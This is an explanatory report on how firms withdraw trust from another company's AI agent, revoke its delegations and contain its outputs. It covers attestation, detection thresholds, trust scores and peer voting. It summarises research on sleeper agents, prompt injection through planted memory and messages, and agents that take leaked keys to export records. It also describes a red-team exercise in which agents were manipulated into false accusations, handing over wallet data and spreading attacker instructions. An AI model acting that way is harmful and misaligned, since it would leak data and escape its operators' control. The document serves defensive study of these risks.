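# Withdrawing trust from another AI system and containing what it has already decided

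## What it means to withdraw trust from another AI system

An AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop: the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the tools it has, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. Companies use agents mostly internally, to write code or process documents. As suppliers, customers and carriers acquire their own agents, some of these systems begin to pass work to one another, and one firm's ordering or pricing comes to depend on a peer, an AI system that another firm runs. A peer may break down, an attacker may take it over, or its operator may become unable to show its integrity, meaning that it runs as intended and that nobody has altered it, hijacked it or fed it corrupted data. The firms that depend on it then have to withdraw their trust, which means they stop accepting it as genuine, revoke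 its permissions, and find out how much of their own work depends on its output.

Trust is a stance that one party takes towards another. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, the property that would justify it. A firm can therefore withdraw trust from a trustworthy AI system or keep relying on an untrustworthy one. Its trust may be based on direct knowledge of the system, a third party's assurance, or the system's past behaviour, although a dishonest system can behave well just to gain trust.

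Inside one company the problem is fairly manageable, because a single organisation governs every agent and can switch any of them off. An organisation cannot switch off another company's agents or inspect their design, configuration or running state, and it cannot on its own reverse a commitment its agent has made to that company. It has to rely on cooperation, contracts or courts, which work at human speed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, warns that compromised behaviour in one component can spread to later steps.

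Connected systems of this kind were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that organisations rarely built systems of agents designed to coordinate. In the closest commercial cases, agents negotiate with people. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers for freight operators such as DHL and Ryder. Replacing the person with a second agent would be a small change in either case.

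### How agents pass work and permission between companies

An agent's deployer is the organisation that runs it and answers for it. A delegation is an arrangement in which one party lets an agent act for it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, give a delegation five parts: who grants it, which agent receives it, which tool it opens, within what scope, and until when. The agent carries proof of the delegation in a credential, usually a token with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. It presents the credential at a gateway, the point where software allows or refuses a request to use a tool or act on the world. An allowed request can cause an effect, such as making a payment, sending a message or changing a file. A relying party is anyone who acts on a peer's credential, message or decision. Agents can also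 delegate in turn, and Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the resulting network as signed arrows from grantor to agent.

Two protocols are common. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an agent uses a tool or a data source. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another, and more than 150 organisations support it, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). An agent often uses both, taking on a job over A2A and calling its tools over MCP.

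Under MCP, an authorization server issues the agent's credentials. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that a client's credentials stay bound to the server that issued them, and that one client may use several such servers in different organisations. A single task can therefore depend on several issuers, none of which can cancel what another has granted. Agents may also keep working long after the person who started the task has gone, using refresh tokens to get a new credential when the old one expires. In that case, waiting for expiry is no substitute for revocation, which means withdrawing a credential or delegation before it expires.

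Under A2A, an agent publishes a card, a small file that lists its name, skills and address and explains how to authenticate to it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and gets back a result. It can also learn the task's state, such as working, completed or failed, but it cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The protocol's designers assumed this opacity from the start. As a result, an agent has little evidence to tell it when a peer begins to fail, since a task can reach the state "completed" even if the answer is wrong.

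Gateways often keep a copy of the permissions they accept, because checking with the issuer at every request takes time. Until a revocation reaches those copies, the system has stale authority, meaning that some part of it still accepts permission the grantor has revoked. Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000, notices after some days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only once, at the beginning, so it closes the deal above the new limit, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

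### An invented case

In this invented case, a retailer runs an ordering agent, A, and a carrier runs a routing agent, B. Both delegate to C, a forecasting agent run by a third firm. C in turn delegates to D, a supplier's agent. Only C delegates to D, so D's permissions depend entirely on C's. If only the retailer withdraws the permissions it gave C, C keeps the ones the carrier gave it.

C supports six decisions a minute, such as how much to order or which route a lorry takes. It goes wrong at 09:00. An alert comes at 09:40, the retailer and the carrier withdraw their delegations at 09:45, and the last gateway enforces the withdrawal at 09:53. Interim decisions are those the firms make with C's help after it goes wrong and before every gateway enforces the withdrawal. If the rate holds steady, there are 318 of them.

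| Period | State of affairs | Minutes | Interim decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 to 09:40 | C is faulty and nobody has noticed | 40 | 240 |
| 09:40 to 09:45 | An alert has come; both delegations still stand | 5 | 30 |
| 09:45 to 09:53 | The firms have withdrawn both delegations; some gateways still accept C | 8 | 48 |
| 09:00 to 09:53 | Whole period | 53 | 318 |

Three quarters of the decisions are made before the alert, so only earlier detection could have prevented them. At 09:40 the retailer has the alert but doesn't yet know that the problem started at 09:00. Somebody has to work out the start time from records before anyone can say which decisions belong among the 240.

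A revocation can also get stuck without anyone noticing, though the last eight minutes may look like ordinary delay. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, separates the stages of a revocation: the issuer records it and queues a notice, a receiver acknowledges the notice and stores it, the gateways enforce it, and the effects stop. The researchers set up eight gateways on a network of 16 cloud machines, with two receivers in charge of four gateways each, and blocked the path from one receiver to its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its four gateways went on admitting every call that reached them. These were 112 of the 225 calls in the test, and all 112 took effect. The proportion means little, because the researchers had assigned about half the calls to those gateways in advance. What matters for the retailer is that the sender's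 records look identical whether or not the gateways have closed, so a firm that treats an acknowledgement as proof of enforcement may be wrong and have no sign of it.

### Identity, authority and reliance

The retailer trusts C in three ways, and it can withdraw any one of them while keeping the others. It accepts C's identity, meaning it believes that messages signed with C's key come from the forecasting firm's agent. It gives C authority to act, such as to read sales records or place orders. It also relies on what C has already produced.

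A2A treats identity and authority separately. An agent's card can carry a signature, and a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the holder of the key signed it. As Ghumare stresses in the second part of the guide, whether to delegate work to the organisation behind that key is a separate decision. So the retailer can end C's delegation at 09:45 and still recognise C's signature. It needs C's key to tell which of the morning's forecasts came from C.

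A system can likewise keep its authority after its identity has been withdrawn. In Liu and colleagues' gateway experiment, the revocation was a log-out that ended the session at the identity server, but four gateways continued to accept the permission they had cached. D poses a related problem because it has its own credential, and a gateway that checks only that credential will not detect that C, on which D's permission depends, has lost its standing. Revocation tools also differ in what they cancel. Certificate revocation lists cancel a certificate, which ties a key to a name, while revocation under OAuth, the permission system on which MCP builds, cancels a token.

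None of this affects C's earlier output. A may still have C's 09:20 forecast in its memory, which it needs no permission to read. In *Airlock* (2026), a study of containment among cooperating agents, cutting a faulty agent's future outgoing links gave a clean result in only 12 of 54 runs, because the fault leaked wherever the agent's output had already reached others. Marking old material as revoked may not be enough either. In the memory systems that *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines, a record's status is stored separately from its text, and only the text reaches the agent's prompt. Unless the application filters out revoked records beforehand, the agent reads them like any others, and one of the systems tested marks records internally without letting the application see the mark.

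Suppose instead that the retailer's staff lose faith in the morning's forecasts and go back to last year's sales figures. They have withdrawn reliance, but C's token still works. An attacker who controls C can place orders directly through the gateway, even though nobody believes the forecasts.

### A peer known to be bad and a peer in doubt

Sometimes a firm knows that a peer is bad, for example because the peer's operator announces a break-in or the peer's messages turn out to contain instructions that an attacker planted. Probably more often, the firm only loses the assurance that the peer is good, though the peer may still be working well. This can happen when the operator changes the underlying model without notice, the logs stop, or an attestation lapses. An attestation is a claim about an agent, such as its model version or its permissions, that a counterparty can check without taking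 the issuer's word for it.

In 2014, the Heartbleed flaw meant that attackers might have copied websites' secret keys. Certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for those keys, revoked certificates in bulk because of that possibility, although some of the keys were presumably safe. One authority, GlobalSign, revoked more than half of the certificates it had issued.

Mismatched definitions can also make one agent doubt another. Reid and colleagues note that two companies may both use a field called "deadline" or "authorised" but mean different things by it. C's output can then look wrong to A even though C is doing exactly what its deployer intends. Where no shared rules bind the two sides, agents cannot tell such a mismatch from an attack.

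What a firm can justify depends on why it is withdrawing trust. Proof that a peer is untrustworthy supports a lasting cutoff, and often establishes a date from which to distrust the peer's output. If the firm only has doubts, it seldom has such a date, and it has more reason to choose steps it can undo. In the invented case, the alert at 09:40 creates only doubt. The retailer and the carrier act on it five minutes and 30 decisions later. If C had been healthy, they would have lost their forecasts unnecessarily by acting.

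### From the alert to readmission

The retailer and the carrier must decide whether the alert justifies cutting C off. They also have to settle who may decide, since the retailer has no power over the carrier's delegation and neither of them runs C. Then they have to determine which of C's permissions to revoke and what should happen to D. The revocation has to reach every gateway that might still accept C, and tasks already under way may keep running until somebody stops them.

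Next the firms deal with C's outputs. They use provenance, the record of which outputs came from which inputs, to put a taint mark on whatever drew on C. They then quarantine the marked material and the work built on it, which prevents both from having any effect without deleting them. The firms must handle the 318 interim decisions separately, because some will have become orders that a supplier has shipped and that the retailer cannot reverse alone. After that, the firms clean the memory their agents share and decide what evidence they would need to let C back in.

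## Deciding when doubt is enough to cut a system off

When the alert about C arrives at 09:40, the retailer has to judge how likely C is to be compromised and whether that likelihood justifies giving up C's forecasts. Six kinds of evidence may be relevant, but a peer that isn't compromised can produce any of them.

| Evidence about C | What it can show | How it could arise if C is healthy |
|---|---|---|
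| Failed attestation | C's software differs from the approved version | The operator installed an upgrade without notice |
| Breach of permissions | C asked for something outside its delegation | Somebody wrote the policy too narrowly, or the model guessed wrong |
| Odd behaviour | C's output or its sequence of steps has changed | Sales really are unusual, or another system sent C bad data |
| Use of a planted credential | C tried a key that no legitimate task requires | C came across the key and took it for a useful one |
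| Notice from C's owner | The owner knows of a fault or break-in, perhaps with a start time | The notice is mistaken or forged |
| Silence | C, its logs or the network has stopped | Maintenance, or an ordinary network failure |

### How far the evidence goes

Attestation relies on a measurement of the code that ran. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a program runs in a protected area of a machine. As the program loads, the machine computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code. The platform then signs that hash together with a fingerprint of the input and the answer. Anyone with the published code can compute its hash and compare it with the signed one. The researchers altered the code, the signed statement or the answer in 210 trials, and verification correctly failed every time. But a match proves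 only that the stated code ran, not that it works well. The code here was a guardrail, a filter on the agent's answers, and one of the guardrails tested caught only 54% of unsafe content.

Attestation can also work between companies. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), the calling firm records its agent's approved model, tools and system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), and the receiving firm compares this record with what the agent is running. In their simulation, the comparison stopped every swapped model, tampered tool and edited prompt. Without it, every swapped model got through. But the comparison can't catch instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, because the model, tools and prompt stay the same, so C could pass the check while following an attacker's instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting an agent's conduct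 as well, by checking its observed actions against limits derived from its authorised job.

Odd behaviour is easier to observe than to interpret. In *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), 15.3% of runs followed a normal sequence of steps and produced wrong outputs, while 40.3% took unusual detours and still reached the right answer. Even when something is plainly wrong, the suspected agent may not be the cause. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) describes how a document planted in shared memory can leave a log that looks exactly like one from a faulty model. *PropGuard* (2026) therefore uses a model to diagnose whether the problem started in the agent itself, in a neighbour's message or in a tool's output. If D has been sending C bad data, the retailer could cut off C and leave D connected.

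Reading what agents write to one another may not help much. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), planted public comments shifted agents' judgements even though the agents almost never repeated the comments' claims. Errors are easier to catch early. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) inserted 346 wrong figures into a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A GPT-4o judge spotted 72.0% of them in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the last agent's, because the later agents turned checkable figures into ratios and then into prose. The retailer should therefore test C's forecasts as they arrive, before A turns them into orders.

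A genuine notice from the owner that its system has been compromised is usually enough reason to cut the system off. When Nguyen and Husain's system refused requests from a partner organisation it had marked as revoked, the share of that partner's attacks it stopped rose from 37% to 93%. But an owner may be slow to discover a compromise or to report it. Silence from C is the weakest evidence, although an attacker may well switch off C's logs. It is stronger evidence if the two firms have agreed how often C must report, because the retailer can then tell when a report is missing.

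### A rule for cutting off

Let p be the probability that C is compromised, L the loss per minute if a compromised C stays connected, and K the cost per minute of cutting off a healthy C. Leaving C connected then costs p·L a minute on average, and cutting it off costs (1 − p)·K. The retailer should cut C off when

p·L > (1 − p)·K, or equivalently p > K / (K + L).

Suppose that one peer in 1,000 is compromised, and that the retailer's detector flags 95% of compromised peers and 7% of healthy ones. The 7% is roughly the rate at which a four-agent pipeline that Safin, Zisad and colleagues built for *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) wrongly blocked legitimate tasks. Among 100,000 peers, the detector flags 95 of the 100 compromised ones and 6,993 of the 99,900 healthy ones. Only 95 of the 7,088 flagged peers are compromised, so after a single alert,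 p is about 1.3%.

Suppose a compromised C would cost the retailer $9,000 a minute and doing without a healthy C would cost $1,000 a minute. Full cutoff is then justified only if p is at least 1,000/10,000, or 10%. After one alert, p is only about 1.3%, so cutting C off would save about $121 a minute on average and cost about $987. A reversible hold is much cheaper. If A keeps receiving C's forecasts but staff approve each order before it goes out, the cost might be $50 a minute. The threshold would then drop to 50/9,050, or about 0.6%, and one alert would be enough to justify the hold. This assumes that the hold prevents the whole loss, but when p is 1.3%, the hold is worth its cost even if it prevents only 41% of the loss.

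The base rate of rogue runs matters as much as the detector. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge coding agents' actions step by step. It flagged 95.4% of the runs in which an agent went rogue and 5.6% of the clean ones. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, as in their larger test set, about 60% of its alerts are real. If one run in 1,000 is rogue, less than 2% are. At the 8.1% rate, 91% of the alerts from a rival detector with 847 fixed patterns would be false. When that detector did flag a rogue run, it was five steps too early on average, responding to harmless code. Such an alert wouldn't help the retailer work out that C went wrong at 09:00.

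A second alert of the same quality from an independent source would raise p to about 16%, enough for full cutoff. A second alert from the same detector is weaker evidence, because whatever misled it once can mislead it again. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for agents about to leak information and found that its flags clustered within runs. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% per call, 59% of runs contained at least one flag, compared with the 69% expected if flags were independent. That may be tolerable if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag halts the agent, more than half of all runs stop. A stricter threshold, set for whole runs, caught only 26% of the leaking runs by their first leak.

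L and K will often be guesses. A firm that can't estimate them can instead decide what rate of false alarms it will tolerate and choose the threshold that catches the most compromised peers within that limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) sets out both approaches. With either one, the firm must first decide whether to count calls, runs or peers.

### Responses in steps

Since a hold needs much less certainty than a cutoff, a firm does better with several responses of increasing severity than with a single switch. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system that works this way. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and every anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row take it to 0.56, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses permission to change anything after the second anomaly, and after the third it loses all its permissions and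 the system isolates it. Normal outcomes raise the score again, but by the system's formula an agent needs about 79 of them to recover from one anomaly.

The system counts blocked requests as anomalies, which exposes an attacker who probes for gaps. But this also means an overly narrow policy could cause the system to isolate a healthy agent after three ordinary requests. Across the 23 settings the designers tried, the number of anomalies that triggered isolation ranged from one to ten.

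*SafeHarness* (2026) restricts tools in order of the damage they can do. Once it detects an attack, it disables destructive tools, and at the next level it also disables network tools. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, requires an undo script for each action the system proposes and passes uncertain cases to a person.

The retailer could respond to the 09:40 alert by immediately holding C's orders, then asking for a new attestation and sending C some forecasting questions whose answers it already knows. A five-minute hold would cost $250 if C turned out to be healthy. If C is compromised, the hold would keep 30 decisions from going through before 09:45. Another independent sign of trouble would then justify revocation.

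### Trust scores that reroute work

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a running score to sleeper agents, which behave well until a trigger sets them off. It treats a group of agents as a network and gives each agent a trust score, T = α/(α + β), where α accumulates evidence of safe conduct and β evidence of unsafe conduct. An unsafe act adds much more to β than a safe act adds to α, so trust falls quickly and recovers slowly.

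A small language model screens every instruction that one agent sends another. It passes the clearly harmless ones and refers the rest to a jury of agents with relevant expertise and good trust scores. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score and stated confidence. The verdict decides whether the instruction goes through, and it also changes the sender's trust score. When an agent's score falls below 0.3, the system removes its connections and replaces it with a copy that has the same role but not its memory.

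Li and colleagues tested this on programming tasks, with about one malicious prompt for every five ordinary tasks, and averaged the results over four agent frameworks and five models. They compared it with isolating an agent as soon as it failed a check.

| Method | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
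| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation stopped slightly more attacks but lost almost a fifth of the ordinary work. Waiting, however, can leave a compromised agent active for a long time. In a case study of 100 turns, the sleeper agent's score first dropped after an attack at turn 7, but the system didn't isolate it until turn 69. Until then, the system has to contain the agent by screening individual instructions. If several compromised agents sit on the same jury, they can vote for one another and defeat that screening.

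The retailer could keep such a score for C, but it couldn't copy the replacement step, because it doesn't run C. It would need a second forecasting supplier, or last year's sales figures, ready as a substitute. A good substitute lowers K, and so lowers the level of doubt at which cutting C off makes sense.

### A peer that stays agreeable while its accuracy collapses

A single trust score is weak if it mostly measures whether a peer is cooperative. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system with five scores, for accuracy, behaviour, adherence to role, social accountability and institutional governance. Accuracy is a prerequisite for the other four, so a low accuracy score lowers them all. The system combines the five scores in an average that leans heavily towards the lowest, and withdraws high-risk permissions when the result falls below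 0.55.

Failures count three times as much as successes. If a peer passes a check with probability ρ, its score for that check settles at ρ / (ρ + 3(1 − ρ)). A peer that passes 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and one that passes 30% of the time settles at about 0.13.

The researchers simulated the scores using random passes and failures, without a language model. For 80 steps the peer passed about 90% of checks of every kind. Its accuracy then fell to 30%, but it still passed 93% of the behaviour checks. Over 400 runs, the system revoked the high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after accuracy fell. A check on behaviour alone never triggered, because under the formula a 93% pass rate keeps the behaviour score near 0.82, well above the limit.

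The speed is less impressive than it looks. Three steps after the collapse, the accuracy score would have fallen only from 0.75 to about 0.68, so the combined score must have been close to 0.55 beforehand. A healthy peer that near the limit could lose its permissions after a short run of bad luck.

The method also needs an accuracy check that gives prompt results. The retailer finds out how good C's forecast was only when the sales figures come in, perhaps days later. In the meantime, it could score C on questions with known answers, provided C can't tell them from real requests.

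### Planted credentials

A planted credential is a fake key that a defender leaves where an intruder is likely to look. Legitimate users have no reason to touch it, so anyone who does is suspect. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested this on AI agents that tried to export records from a mock database whose debugging page leaked the real key.

The bait's location mattered a great deal. In an early trial, an agent ignored decoys placed elsewhere, took the real key and exported the records. In a second study of 60 sessions, the agent exported the records in all 20 with the leak open and in none of the 20 where Ghifiardi had closed it. In the last 20, he replaced the leaked key with a planted one. Again no exports succeeded, so the bait prevented no more than closing the leak did, but it let the gateway identify the agent as the attacker and revoke its access in 19 sessions.

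Ghifiardi then released groups of agents against the same defence. In one run, the gateway cut off three of five attacking agents as soon as each first used the planted key, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the bait was served. It refused their next 58 requests and left the other agents connected. In a different run, it also cut off a legitimate agent that had the correct key in its instructions but visited the debugging page and used the key it found there instead.

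These were single runs with small models, so they don't show how often AI agents take bait. But they undermine the assumption that only attackers take it, since an AI agent may try any key that looks useful. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and responding with a reversible measure. His gateway's revocations expired after 15 minutes.

### What general suspicion costs

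Instead of watching for particular signs, a firm could tell its agents to be wary of everyone. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured how that affects cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, sent one of them a message designed to cause an explosion, and counted how often the group avoided it. Separately, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

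| Defence | Explosion avoided | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to watch for attacks | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to watch for attacks and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing an attack and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The plain instruction to be alert raised safety by about 10 points but lowered cooperation by 35. One version of GPT-4o went from accepting 91.7% of the odd requests to accepting 16.7% when it was also told to warn others. Giving agents a made-up memory of having handled an attack well did not reduce cooperation, and the version of the memory that included warning others gave the best protection of all. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones. Still, a vague warning applies to every peer, including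 those that have given no cause for doubt. If the retailer put one in A's instructions, A might refuse the carrier's legitimate request to reroute a lorry around a flood.

### Recognising a badly set threshold

When a threshold is too low, a healthy peer gets cut off, staff investigate, find nothing and reconnect it, and the same thing happens the following week. Work also slows down because too many agents are idle. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) varied the error rate at which a system temporarily excludes an agent. The strictest setting, 0.10, suppressed errors best but left more agents inactive. Accuracy was highest at 0.20.

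When a threshold is too high, or staff have stopped believing the detector, the log fills with alerts that nobody acted on. False alarms add to the problem because each one takes up attention and makes the next alert easier to ignore. The retailer can check for both false alarms and ignored alerts by counting the cutoffs it later reversed without finding a fault and measuring how long each alert waited for a response.

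A detector can also fail by never raising an alert, which leaves nothing in the log to count. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its detector's threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and in 25 of 48 experimental runs the detector raised no alerts. Successful tasks had reached its highest risk level so often that alerting even at that level would have exceeded the limit. If the retailer sees no alerts one morning, C may be working well or the detector may have failed in this way. The retailer can find out which by staging a fault and seeing whether an alert arrives.

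## Who may revoke whom

A cutoff that is right for the retailer may be wrong for the carrier. Keeping a compromised C would cost the retailer $9,000 a minute and doing without a healthy C would cost it $1,000, so its threshold for revoking C is a 10% probability of compromise. Suppose the carrier plans all its routes around C's forecasts. A compromised C would cost it $4,000 a minute and doing without a healthy C would cost it $6,000, so its threshold is 6,000/10,000, or 60%. After two independent alerts, the probability that C is compromised is about 16%. The retailer should then want to revoke C and the carrier should want to keep it, although both have read the evidence correctly.

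The decision to revoke trust in C could rest with its owner, the issuer of its credentials, a vote of its peers, or an outside authority, or each relying party could decide for itself. Each arrangement gives an attacker a target. If an accusation can get an agent cut off, whoever controls C can try to remove A and B by accusing them.

### False accusations

An attacker may not have to make the accusation itself. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, posted on a forum, sent one another messages and traded. The agents also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low reputation score lost access to some tools.

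The researchers, playing the attacker, manipulated one agent into posting that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to upvote the post and comment on it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that wrote it. Some agents invented supporting details, such as that the target had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and got more downvotes than upvotes. The attacker never posted, and nothing in the thread led back to it.

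Forty-two accusers who have read the same thread provide little more evidence than one. It can also be hard to find out who made the accusation first. In another of the tests, the attacker asked an agent to question a second agent about its setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire, which contained no trace of the attacker. If C told A that B was leaking data, A might likewise pass the warning on in its own words, and the carrier would see an accusation from the retailer.

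How far an accuser can prove its case depends partly on how the agents authenticate their messages. *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks* (Moore, Clulow and colleagues, 2007) studies wireless devices that organise themselves without central control, and distinguishes evidence by who can check it. If device C has signed two contradictory statements, device A can show both to anyone. If A and C instead authenticate their messages with a shared secret key, A knows that a message came from C, but device B can't rule out that A wrote it. If C fails to send a message, A has no evidence to show, so B can't tell whether A's accusation is honest.

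### The owner or the issuer revokes

The forecasting firm can stop C for every customer at once. It can also read C's logs and configuration, so it is best able to recognise a false accusation. But it loses business by admitting a fault, and an attacker who has broken into its systems may also control the off switch.

The issuer of a credential may know even less. In *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) studied cars that exchange safety warnings by radio. They argued against waiting for the issuer because it may be out of reach, or may not know of the misbehaviour, especially if nobody has stolen a key. C could keep sending bad forecasts under a valid key, and the issuer would have no reason to notice.

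If the forecasting firm acts at 09:45, the carrier also loses C, even though the carrier calculates that a 16% probability of compromise doesn't justify the loss. This arrangement works best when the owner can investigate quickly and move that probability close to 0 or 100%.

### Each relying party decides for itself

The retailer can instead withdraw its own delegation and leave the carrier's in place. It needs nobody's consent to do this, and if it acted on a false accusation, the carrier still keeps its forecasts. Browser makers follow the same principle when they stop trusting a certificate authority.

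In the invented case, separate decisions are also cheaper. With p at 16%, the expected costs per minute are:

| Decision | Retailer | Carrier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep C | $1,440 | $640 | $2,080 |
| Both cut C off | $840 | $5,040 | $5,880 |
| Retailer cuts C off, carrier keeps it | $840 | $640 | $1,480 |

The figures do not account for the information the two firms exchange. The carrier's agent B continues to plan routes from C's forecasts and sends A the delivery times, so the retailer still depends on C indirectly. The more the two firms rely on each other's work, the less a separate cutoff protects either of them.

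The retailer and the carrier can share what they know without either one's decision binding the other. Moore and colleagues proposed that each device regularly broadcast a "buddy list" of the neighbours it trusts. A cautious device might drop a neighbour as soon as one other device had done so, while a more relaxed one might keep any neighbour that two others still supported. If the retailer took C off its list at 09:45, the carrier would know at once and could start checking C's forecasts or wait for better evidence.

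### The peers vote

A binding vote could revoke C for everyone, which the retailer can't do alone, and a single false accuser couldn't win the vote. But Clulow and Moore describe several problems with voting in *Suicide for the Common Good*. A dishonest voter loses nothing by casting a false vote. Attackers can gather to form a local majority or vote under invented names. They can also avoid revocation by misbehaving in front of fewer devices than the vote requires. For example, C could send bad forecasts to the retailer and good ones to the carrier, and the carrier would then honestly vote to keep C.

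There are hardly enough voters anyway. If A votes to remove C and B votes to keep it, D decides, and D would lose its own permissions if C were removed.

Requiring more votes to expel a device makes abuse harder but gives attackers more time. Raya and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a sum to be minimized, n + M/n, where n is the number of votes required and M is the number of attackers. The first term is the time it takes to collect the votes, and the second is the number of honest devices the attackers could expel by voting together, since each expulsion takes n of them. The sum is smallest when n = √M. With nine attackers, requiring three votes gives a sum of 6, compared with 10 for requiring either one vote or nine.

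Voters may also hold back in the hope that others will act. In the same study each car could abstain, vote, or sacrifice its own identity to expel the attacker. When the harm from an attacker was a fixed amount, it paid every car to leave the work to the last ones in line. In simulation those cars had driven out of range by the time their turn came, and nobody expelled anyone. When the harm grew with every step of delay, early action paid. If a sacrifice costs 1, a vote costs v and each step of delay costs δ, voting is the better choice while

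v + (r − 1)δ < 1,

where r is the number of votes still missing, provided enough voters remain. With the study's values, v = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, that holds for up to ten missing votes. Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, in *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, added incentives meant to secure the revocation of malicious devices even when those devices collude.

### How many liars a vote can survive

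Before agents can act together on an accusation, they have to agree on what the accuser said. Suppose C tells A that D is compromised but tells B that D is sound. When A and B compare what they heard, A can't tell whether C told them different things or B is misquoting C. If B is lying, A should believe C, so A concludes that D is compromised. B reasons the same way about A and concludes that D is sound. The two honest agents then act on opposite conclusions.

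Adding a fourth agent, E, solves the problem. C makes its statement to A, B and E, and each of them tells the other two what it heard, then goes by the majority of the three versions. If C lies, the other three have the same three versions and reach the same answer. If E lies, A and B each have two true versions and one false one, so the majority is true.

Without signatures, n parties can reach agreement despite f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1, so tolerating one liar requires at least four parties and tolerating two requires seven. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Moore and colleagues concluded that revocation requires more than two thirds of the devices to be honest, rather than a simple majority, unless everyone can verify the evidence.

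Signatures reduce the number of honest parties needed, because B can show A what C signed, but only if messages arrive within a known time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, tolerating f faulty agents still requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total, since nobody can tell a faulty agent that stays silent from an honest one that is slow. In either case, the agents can agree on an accusation that is false. For example, four honest agents can agree that D is compromised because C made an honest mistake.

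### Agents that fail together

The formula holds for any number of liars f, but somebody has to estimate f, usually by assuming that agents fail independently. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of being compromised. A group of four can survive one liar, and if failures are independent, the chance that it contains more than one is about 1.4%. A group of seven can survive two, and the chance that it contains more than two is about 0.4%. But if all the agents run on the same model, a message that deceives one may deceive them all. The risk then stays near 5% however many agents vote.

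Agents built on the same model can share blind spots, and a faulty update can reach all of them on the same day. They may also raise the same false alarm about a healthy peer, which would look like independent confirmation. A vote among six agents can tolerate only one dishonest member, but in one of Microsoft's tests a single message worked on all six agents in the group. The message told an agent to send back its owner's private wallet data and forward the instructions to another agent, and it kept circulating for more than twelve minutes.

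The formula also assumes that each party has one vote. Microsoft Research, playing the attacker, registered three agents with official-sounding names through the standard sign-up. Each contacted other agents about the same invented audit and named the other two as fellow auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One heard from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, and timestamps. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. These agents had checked the story, but only with the attacker's own accounts. Some agents refused, and one of them pointed out that several agents making the same claim did not prove they had authority.

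If the retailer and the carrier hold votes, they should give the votes to organisations rather than to individual agents. They should count two agents as independent sources only if the agents run on different models and saw the evidence separately. Even then, the same trick may work on both models.

### Making the accuser pay

Clulow and Moore proposed deterring false accusations by removing the accuser along with the accused. A device that sees another misbehave broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the other device, and every device that receives the note ignores both from then on. One honest witness is enough to remove a malicious device, but an attacker who lies loses one of its own devices for each honest one it removes.

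*Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) compared voting with a milder version, in which the accusing car temporarily lost its right to send messages but could still receive them. The researchers simulated 150 cars in a city and measured how long each was exposed to a bad transmitter it had not yet blocked. With no exclusion, the average was 29.8 seconds.

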